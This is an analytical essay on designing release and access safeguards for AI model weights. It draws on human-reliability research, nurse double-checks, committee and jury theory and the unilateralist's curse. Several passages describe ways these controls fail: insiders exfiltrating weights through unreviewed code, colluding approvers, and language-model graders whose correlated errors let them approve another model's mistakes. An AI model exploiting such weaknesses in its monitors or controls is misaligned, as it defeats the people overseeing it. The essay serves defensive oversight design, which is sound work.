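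Under Anthropic's plan, an employee who needed access would give a reason, confirm her identity with a physical security device and get another employee's approval. She would then receive temporary access with only the permissions the job required. Nobody would have powerful access all the time, and researchers would work through tools that kept them away from the weights. Anthropic also planned to monitor access to the weights and to plant fake ones to detect anyone who tried to take them.

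The plan paired this with mandatory code review, in which a second engineer must approve a change to the company's software before it takes effect. This closes a way around the access rule. Software has to read the weights every time a model answers a customer, so an engineer who could change that software alone might add a few lines that send a copy elsewhere, without ever asking for access.

Code review is closer to two-person integrity than request approval is, because the reviewer has to understand the code, whereas someone approving a request mainly has to confirm that a colleague has a genuine reason for it. A reviewer who approves a long change after skimming it and seeing a familiar line in the expected place is making the same mistake as the checker at Citibank.

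Separation of duties matters here too. Suppose one administrator can approve access requests, change the list of approvers and delete the records of who opened what. She can name a friend as an approver, copy the weights and erase the evidence, and the system will still appear to require two people. She has roughly the powers that Leeson had in Singapore. Different people should therefore use the weights, run the approval system and read the records, and those who read the records should be able to report to someone outside the team they are checking.

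These measures work best against an ordinary employee acting alone. Two employees who collude can satisfy a two-person rule, and a very skilled one may find a way around it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the plan was meant to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic has since rewritten the whole framework, but the change amounted to an admission that it is hard to stop a capable employee. A developer can make collusion less likely by choosing approvers from another team who have no stake in the project and no close tie to the person asking.

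Even a perfect system for controlling access would not settle whether to release a model. If a chief executive decides to publish the weights against the advice of the head of safety testing, the employee who approves access will confirm that the decision is genuine, and the engineer who reviews the upload code will find no errors in it.

Asking more executives to sign the decision might not help much if they all own shares that would rise with a successful launch. The experiments were about lying and bribery, so they are only loosely relevant to releasing a model. Still, they are a reason to want at least one signature from someone who will earn the same whether or not the launch goes ahead.

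## When a second checker catches errors

Approval from someone with nothing to gain from a launch adds little if that person is likely to make the same mistake as everyone else. Three people approved Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment because all three misread the same screen. The value of a second checker depends on how often each checker misses faults and how often both miss the same ones.

Suppose each of two checkers misses 1 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, meaning unrelated to each other, the second will catch 99 percent of what the first lets through, and both will miss only one fault in 10,000. *Dependence* is the degree to which one checker's mistake makes the next checker more likely to make the same mistake. Even a little dependence can greatly increase the share of faults that both miss.

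### Putting numbers on dependence

For decades, engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have had to put numbers on dependence. Many use a method by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, who wrote Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. In a 1980 draft, they called it "most unusual" for a worker and a checker to have no dependence. They defined five levels of dependence, and *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formula for each. N is the chance that the second checker would miss a fault if the first had no influence. The last two columns assume that each checker alone misses 1 percent of faults.

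| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | With N = 0.01 | Chance that both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

All five have the form d + (1 − d)N, where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It is as if the second checker repeats the first one's miss a fraction d of the time and otherwise works independently, with probability N of missing the error.

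Even low dependence between the checkers lets through six times as many faults as no dependence, and under high dependence the second person only halves the errors. A more careful second checker hardly helps when dependence is high, because someone who alone would miss one fault in 1,000, instead of one in 100, would still miss about half of what the first person missed.

The numbers are less precise than the formulas make them look. Swain and Guttmann chose values that gave believable answers and expected others to revise them. Yang and Park report that the values have no documented technical basis and that engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Their own first estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from 20 to 100 percent dependence across eight pairs of actions. But each estimate is based on one or two double failures, and the same student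 performed both actions, so the estimates are weak evidence about a separate checker.

The handbook is more useful on what causes dependence. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels with a tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice in the same direction will probably repeat any slip, so dependence is high. Adding the column upwards the second time makes dependence low, though not zero, because the person may again misread a badly written 3 as an 8. Waiting a day makes the two additions almost independent, but the same person will probably still misread an ambiguous instruction on the form in the same way.

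If a customer gives a professional tax preparer a false but believable record of expenses, the preparer cannot catch the falsehood, however skilled he is.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide some of the best field evidence, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, wants to end most mandatory double-checks, based largely on research she led.

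In the main study, observers followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses to about 1,500 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had a second check then compared the observers' notes with the children's records. For nearly 70 percent of doses, hospital policy required an independent double-check, in which neither nurse told the other what to expect. Nurses did this for 1 percent of those doses, and for 93 percent they shared information while checking, such as the drug's name.

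The required double-checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. These counts excluded timing errors but included any other departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes on average.

This is strong evidence against double-checking as nurses did it, but almost no evidence about independent checking, because they made only 36 independent checks when policy required them. When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. One plausible reason is that a nurse who asks for a second check often has a specific doubt, so both nurses pay attention.

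Other hospital evidence is thin, and much of it does not distinguish real checks from nominal ones. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied with double-checking. None of the 13 tested whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

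Konwinski, Steenland and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, studied a ward that stopped requiring these checks. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the study covered 37,968 high-risk doses over 40 months, and the rate of medication problems was no lower when two nurses had checked. The sample is large but comes from one ward, and the researchers did not assign checks at random.

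Westbrook's team has since tested independent checking properly, in simulations where 82 nurses prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes as two independent checkers. Single nurses caught about 66 percent of the errors and pairs about 78 percent. Pairs would have caught 89 percent if the two nurses' misses had been fully independent of each other.

Single nurses missed 34 percent of errors and pairs missed 22 percent, so the second nurse missed about two-thirds of what got past the first. The formula then gives a d of about 0.49, almost exactly the handbook's value for high dependence, even though the experiment required the two nurses to work separately. This calculation assumes that the first nurse was as careful in a pair as alone. She was probably less careful, since Westbrook reports that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect a planted error when working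 in pairs.

Only nurses with at least five years' experience gained from independent checking. They improved from 63 percent alone to 83 percent in pairs, while less experienced nurses fell from 73 to 67 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

### Why people check less carefully together

Social loafing is psychologists' term for putting less effort into a shared task than one would alone. It differs from strict dependence between checkers, because a person can slack off without copying anyone's mistake, but it also makes a second check less effective than the arithmetic implies.

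How well a second person catches errors seems to depend a good deal on what they can see. Cymek (2024) ran two experiments, reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, each with about 60 people. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors.

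In the first experiment, the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. Neither group reduced its effort. Cymek combined the two groups' results and found that together they caught 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone. Two independent inspectors would have caught about 64 percent, so the results showed no sign that dependence between the inspectors reduced detection.

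In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by their partner. A script actually made them, marking every target until the last quarter of the images and then stopping. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 8.9. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not reliably different from either figure, so some of the gap may be because first inspectors tried harder knowing a colleague would see their work. The pairs still found far more of the unmarked targets than people working alone.

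Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews are less encouraging. Second readers spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a very reliable colleague had already checked it, but not when the colleague was less reliable. In a simulated chemical plant, two people monitoring the same automated process each checked it so much less than someone working alone that together they did no better. Telling people that the experimenters would track their individual performance largely prevented the drop.

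A machine, like a colleague, can make a second checker miss more errors. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a fairly reliable robot had inspected them. Of five defects that the robot missed, people working after it found 3.3 on average, while people working alone found 4.2.

### Can extra checks make things worse?

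After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards might produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists three ways this could happen. A *common-mode error* defeats several safeguards at once, and each new guard adds another chance of one because he may be working for the thieves. *Social shirking* means that guards make less effort because they rely on each other. *Overcompensation* means that people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

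Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security force that kept adding guards, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how often the problem occurs in real organisations.

Overcompensation may be the most serious of the three for an AI developer. A chief executive who knows that three teams will review a model might approve a more dangerous training run or a tighter launch date than she would relying on her own judgement alone. The reviews would then have to catch more problems just to keep the company as safe as before.

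Defenders of redundancy reply that badly run checks are a reason to run them better. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) supports independent double-checks when hospitals use them selectively. It cites studies in which these checks caught up to 95 percent of errors, which at best would cut an error rate of 10 percent to 0.5 percent. But if the second nurse would miss 10 percent of errors alone and is highly dependent on the first, the rate falls only to 5.5 percent.

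Cymek's experiments support the defenders of second checks more than the critics, because pairs outperformed single inspectors even when the second person could see the first one's marks. Loafing usually seems to reduce the benefit of a second checker without eliminating it. Sagan's warning is more persuasive as an argument against adding checks by reflex than as a prediction that they will usually do harm. ISMP and Westbrook also disagree less than they seem to, since Westbrook would let nurses ask for a second check when they think they need one. A few real checks seem to be a better use of people than many nominal ones.

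### When the checkers are language models

AI developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, review code and look for misbehaviour. A developer can run a thousand such reviewers cheaply, and they don't get tired. But the more similar their mistakes are, the less a thousand reviewers improve on one.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. On another set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

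This measure differs from the handbook's dependence, which concerns how often the second checker errs at all, but it matters just as much when one model grades another. Suppose a grader without an answer key is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If it picks the same wrong answer as the first model on 60 percent of the questions both get wrong, it will approve 30 percent of the first model's mistakes. If it picked at random among three wrong answers, it would approve about 17 percent.

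Choosing a grader from another company helps only modestly. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the first set of questions and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different companies and designs. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 using a different measure.

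Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because two good models that both correctly answer a wrongly marked question are counted as making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when they compared models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings, so faulty keys are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models are older than those developers use now, and exam questions are very different from safety reviews. Still, if better models share more mistakes, progress in AI will not by itself make AI reviewers more independent.

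In their experiment, AI graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted mistakes they would have made too. They underrated stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they got wrong themselves. A developer that uses its previous model to grade a new one without an answer key could therefore underestimate the new model. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or biology, this error could lead the developer to wrongly approve the model.

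### Three signatures on one report

In a release review, the team that built a model might write the evaluation report, and the heads of security, policy and legal affairs might each read and sign it. All three would be relying on the same report. Suppose the team tested the model's safety filter only in English, and the filter fails in Korean. If the report does not mention languages, the three readers are like the tax preparer with the false expenses. They may catch a conclusion that does not follow from the results, but not a failure that nobody tested for.

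The authors also want to release the model, which makes matters worse because they decide which tests to run, which odd results to investigate and which to put in an appendix. Every reader's judgment then depends on those choices.

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose the team fails to notice a dangerous capability 10 percent of the time, and each reviewer would miss it equally often if testing the model alone. If each of the three readers is highly dependent on the person before, the chance that all four miss it is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 1.7 percent. But the true figure could be close to 10 percent, because a danger missing from the report is missing for all three readers. A single reviewer who runs her own tests, with low dependence on the team, lowers the chance to 0.1 × 0.145, or about 1.5 percent, so she does at least as well as three readers who rely on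 the team's evidence.

Readers can catch more errors if they know what the results should look like. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who miscalibrates the first of three instruments because he set up his test equipment wrongly. They estimate a 90 percent chance that he will become suspicious and recheck his equipment when the second instrument also seems to need adjusting. A release reviewer could also become suspicious if a new model scored worse than its predecessor on every hacking test, since a broken test is a more likely explanation than a weaker model. She can make that comparison only if the report puts the two models' results side by side.

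### Making a check more independent

Giving the reviewer separate data is the most important improvement. She should be able to read the model's raw answers and choose her own sample, instead of relying on examples the team selected.

Separate tests can catch errors that a review of the first group's raw answers would miss, because those answers don't help if the questions were wrong. Ideally, a second group writes its tests before seeing the first group's. It should include people with different training, who are less likely to misread an ambiguous threshold in the same way. A second language model running the same tests is a weaker substitute.

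Each reviewer should also write down her judgement and her reasons before she hears anyone else's. This reproduces the condition in which Cymek found no loafing, and leaves a record of who noticed what. It also protects junior reviewers from deferring too early. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation.

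Reviewers can't check work independently if they don't have time. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks or did them less rigorously because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads or couldn't find a free colleague. They warn that a record of a completed check does not prove that the check was independent. A developer with few qualified reviewers would do better to reserve independent review for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, than to demand it for every update and get signatures without independent review.

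A developer can also measure the dependence between reviewers. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans, partly because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. A developer could plant known faults in practice evaluation reports in the same way. Suppose a reviewer misses 20 percent of planted faults when she works alone, but misses 12 of the 20 that got past the first reviewer, or 60 percent. Solving d + (1 − d) × 0.2 = 0.6 gives a d of 0.5, which is high dependence. The second reviewer catches only 40 percent of the faults the first one missed, compared with the 80 percent she catches when working alone.

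Making checkers more independent also produces more false alarms, because each checker adds her own. When Cymek's inspectors could not see each other's marks, pairs raised an average of 3.0 false alarms over 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. If every reviewer can block a model's release, some false alarms will stop releases that should have gone ahead.

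## How many people should hold a veto

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how the number of people who must approve a project affects an organisation's balance between approving bad projects and rejecting good ones. They assumed that everyone wants the same outcome, and that each reviewer judges the project alone and reports only a yes or a no.

Suppose each of n reviewers independently approves a project with probability p. If all n must agree, the organisation accepts the project with probability pⁿ. Sah and Stiglitz call this a *hierarchy* when the project passes from one level to the next. In a *polyarchy*, any one reviewer can accept the project, so the organisation rejects it only if all n reviewers do. The probability of acceptance is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A *committee* lies between these extremes and accepts a project when at least k of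 its n members approve.

If a developer gives every reviewer a veto and all of them actually look at the model, it is using the same rule as a hierarchy, where a model passes only if every reviewer approves it. Suppose each reviewer passes an unsafe model 20 percent of the time and blocks a safe one 10 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Reviewers | Unsafe models released if anyone can block | Safe models blocked if anyone can block | Unsafe models released if anyone can release | Safe models blocked if anyone can release |
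| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% | 36% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 27% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41% | 67% | 0.001% |

Each extra veto stops far fewer additional unsafe models than the one before, but blocks almost as many additional safe ones. The second veto stops another 16 of every 100 unsafe models and blocks another 9 of every 100 safe ones, while the third stops only about 3 more unsafe models and blocks 8 more safe ones. Extra vetoes would be even less useful if the reviewers' judgments were not independent.

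Real organisations show the same pattern. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance*, studied more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more of their managers to agree bought fewer bad stocks but also missed more good ones.

### When another veto pays

Whether a veto is worth having depends on how much harm each type of error does. Let H be the average harm from releasing an unsafe model and C the average loss from blocking a safe one. Suppose 5 percent of proposed releases are unsafe, so that 1,000 proposals contain 50 unsafe models and 950 safe ones.

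One reviewer with a veto lets through 10 unsafe models and blocks 95 safe ones. Two reviewers who each hold a veto let through 2 unsafe models and block 180.5 safe ones. The second veto therefore prevents 8 unsafe releases but blocks 85.5 more safe models, so it is worth adding if 8H is more than 85.5C, which means H is more than about 11 times C. A third veto prevents only 1.6 more unsafe releases and blocks about 77 more safe models, so it is worth adding only if H is more than about 48 times C.

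In general, adding a veto to n existing ones pays when

H/C > (0.95/0.05) × (0.1/0.8) × (0.9/0.2)ⁿ = 2.375 × 4.5ⁿ.

The 0.95/0.05 is the ratio of safe proposals to unsafe ones. The 0.1/0.8 is the new reviewer's rate of objecting to safe models divided by the rate for unsafe ones. The last factor accounts for the earlier reviewers, since the new veto matters only when all of them have approved, and each is 4.5 times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one. Each further veto therefore needs stakes 4.5 times as high as the one before, about 216 for the fourth and 974 for the fifth.

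These thresholds depend heavily on the share of proposals that are unsafe. The second veto is worth adding above a ratio of about 56 if 1 percent are unsafe, and above 2.25 if 20 percent are. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that an organisation facing worse proposals should require more approvals. A developer that fixes most problems before the final review therefore needs fewer vetoes at that review than one that rushes half-tested models to it.

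H is also hard to estimate, because it is an average that includes unsafe models that do no damage. Suppose a wrongful stop costs $100 million (C) and the worst outcome of an unsafe release is $200 billion in damage. If 1 in 100 unsafe releases ends that way, H is at least $2 billion, or 20 times C, which justifies two vetoes. If 1 in 10 does, H is at least $20 billion, or 200 times C, which justifies three. Nobody can currently tell with much confidence which rate is closer to the truth, so the formula is better for checking whether a proposed number of vetoes is absurd than for choosing the exact number.

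Reviews also take time. A hierarchy saves some work because a model that fails an early review goes no further. The saving is small here because most models are safe. Three reviewers working in sequence would do an average of 2.6 reviews per model instead of 3. But if each review takes two weeks, approving a safe model would take six weeks, instead of two if all three reviewed it at once. Sah and Stiglitz note that such delays can reduce a project's value when competitors are working on the same thing.

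### Weights that nobody can recall

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every step before release matters more when nobody can recall the weights afterward, and the formula gives a rough estimate of how much more.

Suppose an unsafe model does $200 million of damage a month, and wrongly blocking a safe one costs $10 million. If the developer notices the damage and withdraws the model after a month, H is 20 times C and two vetoes are enough. If the developer has published the weights and the damage continues for two years, H is 480 times C, which justifies four vetoes.

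That overstates the harm if attackers would soon have had an equally capable model from elsewhere. If they would have had one after six months, publication causes only six months of damage, the ratio falls to 120, and three vetoes are enough. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this effect. Withholding an AI model delays only people who have no substitute for it. A state agency may steal or buy an equivalent model, but amateurs often can't, so publication gives them almost the full benefit of the new one. The developer should therefore discount the harm done by sophisticated attackers much more than that done by everyone else.

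Commey also shows why C may be larger than it looks. A block delays defenders too, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software, and they may take longer than a well-funded attacker to find a substitute. Commey compares keeping a model under the developer's control with three ways of publishing its weights, one of which gives selected defenders a head start. Keeping control was best in 8 percent of the cases he tried when he varied his assumptions a little, and in 32 percent when he varied them widely. His inputs are illustrative, so neither figure is an estimate of how often developers should withhold weights. The difference between the two figures supports the position of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that developers should weigh harms and benefits for each model rather than commit in advance to publishing.

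### Four signatures out of five

A developer can also use several reviewers without giving any one of them a veto. Suppose five people review each model, with the same error rates as before, and the developer releases it if at least four approve.

| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.8% | 27% |
| Five reviewers, all must approve | 0.03% | 41% |
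| Five reviewers, four must approve | 0.7% | 8% |
| Five reviewers, three must approve | 5.8% | 0.9% |

Requiring four approvals out of five makes both errors less likely than giving each of three reviewers a veto. One mistaken objection no longer blocks a safe model, and an unsafe model is released only if at least four reviewers wrongly approve it. If H is 100 times C, the average loss per proposal is 0.30C with three vetoes and 0.11C with the four-out-of-five rule, not counting the two extra reviewers' time. Requiring all five approvals would lower the average loss further only if H were more than 974 times C. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* similarly concludes that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

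The calculation wrongly treats the reviewers as interchangeable. In a real review, one person may understand biology, another computer security and a third the model's tendency to deceive its users. If only the biologist can recognise a biological danger, the other four will approve the model whatever she finds, and under a four-out-of-five rule it will pass despite her objection.

Adding vetoes also helps less when the reviewers are specialists. Three specialists who each hold a veto still miss 20 percent of unsafe models if only one of them can catch any given danger. They may also block 27 percent of safe models, since each can raise a false alarm. When a developer counts its vetoes, it should count the people able to catch the same danger. One workable compromise is to have several people review each kind of danger and let each group block the release unless most of its members approve.

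### Reviewers who allow for one another

So far each reviewer has acted only on what she found. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied jurors who also think about how their votes combine, on juries that must be unanimous to convict. In their model, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant, even though most people expect the rule to protect the innocent.

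When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with a doubt may reason that if her vote matters, the other eleven have seen evidence of guilt, so her doubt is probably mistaken and she should vote to convict. If several jurors reason this way, they can convict a defendant whose guilt many of them doubted.

A developer that gives everyone a veto needs unanimity to release a model, as a jury needs it to convict. Releasing an unsafe model therefore corresponds to convicting an innocent person, since unanimity is supposed to prevent both mistakes. The danger is that reviewers will approve models they have doubts about. If a company instead needed unanimity to *block* a release, its reviewers would, by the same reasoning, be more likely to block safe models.

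Suppose five reviewers each hold a veto and H is 100 times C. One reviewer's tests give an alarming result. On that evidence alone, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 30 percent, and she should object. But her objection changes the outcome only if the other four approve. If they do, and their approvals reflect their own tests, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. The expected harm of releasing the model is then about a tenth of C, so she should approve it.

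The reviewers can't all ignore their alarms, because then a signature would carry no information. In equilibrium, where no reviewer could do better by changing only her own behaviour, a reviewer who gets an alarm still signs about 20 percent of the time. With twelve reviewers, the figure is about 60 percent.

| Vetoes | Unsafe models released: reviewers follow their own tests | Unsafe models released: reviewers allow for one another | Safe models blocked: reviewers follow their own tests | Safe models blocked: reviewers allow for one another |
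| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 41% | 34% |
| 12 | Almost none | 1.0% | 72% | 38% |

With three vetoes, a reviewer with an alarm should still object at these stakes, so nothing changes. Beyond three, extra vetoes stop helping. Twelve reviewers both release more unsafe models and block more safe ones than three do.

The change comes after the third veto because the ratio of H to C at which a reviewer with an alarm should start signing is exactly the ratio below which the last veto wasn't worth adding. Sah and Stiglitz recognised part of this. They left out reviewers who approve regardless of the evidence, arguing that a well-run organisation would do better with a smaller committee.

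Few reviewers are likely to do this calculation, but it is common to reason informally that someone else would have caught a real problem. That assumption is much less safe when all five have read the same report. *When Consensus Acquits* goes further, arguing that unanimity itself becomes untrustworthy if someone may have captured the judges. This could explain why the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted defendants whom every judge had voted to convict.

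Reviewers who share their findings before they sign have less need to guess what the others know. But requiring unanimity may not encourage them to share. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. A simpler precaution is for each reviewer to record in writing what her tests found, separately from whether she would block the release. If three reviewers report alarming findings but all five sign, the company will then know that there is something to discuss.

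### The most optimistic and the most pessimistic

The right-hand half of the first table shows what happens when anyone can release a model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose several people can each take some step alone, all want what is best for everyone, and each acts if she thinks the step would do more good than harm. Their estimates will differ by chance. The step goes ahead if even one estimate is high enough, so the decision depends on the most optimistic person, who is the most likely to have overestimated the benefit.

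In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a person deciding alone takes the harmful action 16 percent of the time. With four people who can each act alone, at least one does so about half the time. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

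Bostrom and colleagues point out that a right to block has the same flaw in reverse. If any of four people can stop a step that is worth taking by the same margin, someone stops it about half the time, and the most pessimistic person decides. They cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies the point to publishing. A member of a review panel who suppresses an article that the rest think harmless acts unilaterally, just as an author does by ignoring everyone's warnings.

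An AI developer can have too many people who can act alone and too many who can block a release. If any of ten engineers can copy the weights, the least cautious of them decides whether the weights get out. Similarly, when several developers have similar models and any of them can publish, the least cautious developer decides whether such a model becomes public. Dual control over the weights removes the engineers' power to act alone. But if the company then gives each of ten executives a veto over official releases, the most nervous of them can block a release that the other nine support.

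One remedy is for each person to allow for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for a version of the model where good and bad steps are equally likely. If two people can each act alone, each should do so only if her estimate of the step's value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. By symmetry, if four people each hold a veto, each should use it only if her estimate is at least 1 standard deviation below zero. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, likewise writes that people who can each block a project should raise their estimate of its benefit.

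The same reasoning leads a juror to ignore her doubts. It improves the result for a group that already has too many vetoes, but it also weakens each veto, so the company would do better to give fewer people a veto. Even the arbitrary rule that only the tallest person in the group may decide works nearly as well as having everyone adjust, and a majority vote comes close to the best possible result.

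The two versions of the curse are mathematically symmetrical, but a wrongful stop is easier to undo than the publication of dangerous weights. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI falls under all three. He was writing mainly about people who act alone, and his argument is a reason to worry more about one person's mistaken release than one person's mistaken veto.

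Armstrong also objects to applying the idea everywhere, because many institutions already correct for the problem it addresses. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Similarly, a developer can be less cautious about a small training experiment with several reviews still ahead than about publishing a model's weights.

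A broader objection is that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War when his colleagues would not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds other examples, including Harriet Tubman, and argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse can be real even if it has helped to offset excessive deference.

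The objection seems stronger for vetoes than for releases. A company that wants to launch encourages its optimists, while someone who blocks the launch may annoy all her colleagues. A reader commenting on the same essay adds that the curse depends on everyone pursuing the common good. A majority vote can't cancel errors that all lean the same way, as they might if the voters are executives who own shares in the company.

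Suppose reviewers are reluctant to object and speak up only half the time when they get an alarming result. A single reviewer then lets 60 percent of unsafe models through instead of 20 percent, and a second veto is worth adding once H is about 4 times C, instead of 11. But adding vetoes is an inefficient way to make up for this reluctance. It would take seven of these reviewers to catch more unsafe models than two who always speak up, and the seven would block 30 percent of safe models, compared with 19 percent for the two.

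## Shared and personal responsibility

Reviewers with doubts about a model may also keep quiet because nobody will blame any one of them if the release goes wrong. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he points out that people who share responsibility are then also less likely to recognize it.

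The word "responsible" has at least three meanings here. Someone is *causally* responsible for a harm if something she did or failed to do helped bring it about. She is *morally* responsible if, in addition, nobody forced her and she knew, or should have known, what she was doing. She is *legally* responsible if a court or regulator can penalise her or order her to pay damages. An engineer who unknowingly installs a faulty safety filter may have helped cause a disaster without being to blame. The company may owe damages for a harm to which hundreds of employees each contributed a little.

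Responsibility for deciding also differs from responsibility for informing. A tester is responsible for the accuracy and completeness of her report, while the executive who reads it is responsible for what he does next, including the questions he fails to ask. Thompson notes that the people who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know about it. In his view, not knowing does not always excuse an executive. An executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's exact mistake, but some mistakes are so common that any competent executive should guard against them.

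Blaming the organisation as a whole does not solve the problem, because then every member is equally guilty or equally excused. It also makes the failure harder to fix. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and wrote that information "was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it. Thompson argues that anyone redesigning the agencies involved would not know from this which jobs to change.

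### Witnesses to a seizure

The best-known experiment on shared responsibility followed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched and done nothing, though later research has questioned this account. Darley and Latané suspected that the number of witnesses partly explained the reported inaction (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968).

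Each student in their experiment sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom to what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One of the recorded students mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he seemed to have one, choking and asking for help until his voice cut out after about two minutes. The real student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. The main comparison involved 52 women.

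| Other witnesses the student believed were listening | Students | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one witness reports before the voice cuts out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, for the chance that at least one of n witnesses reports, where P is each witness's probability of reporting. Five witnesses were no more likely than one to get help in that time, because each was much less likely to act.

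Darley and Latané called this *diffusion of responsibility*. They suggested that witnesses also share the potential blame, and that each can tell herself someone else is already dealing with the emergency. Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. They were not indifferent, and seemed to be still deciding whether to act.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) later confirmed the effect on individuals but made it look less alarming. It combined studies of more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the situation looked dangerous and when the bystanders knew each other.

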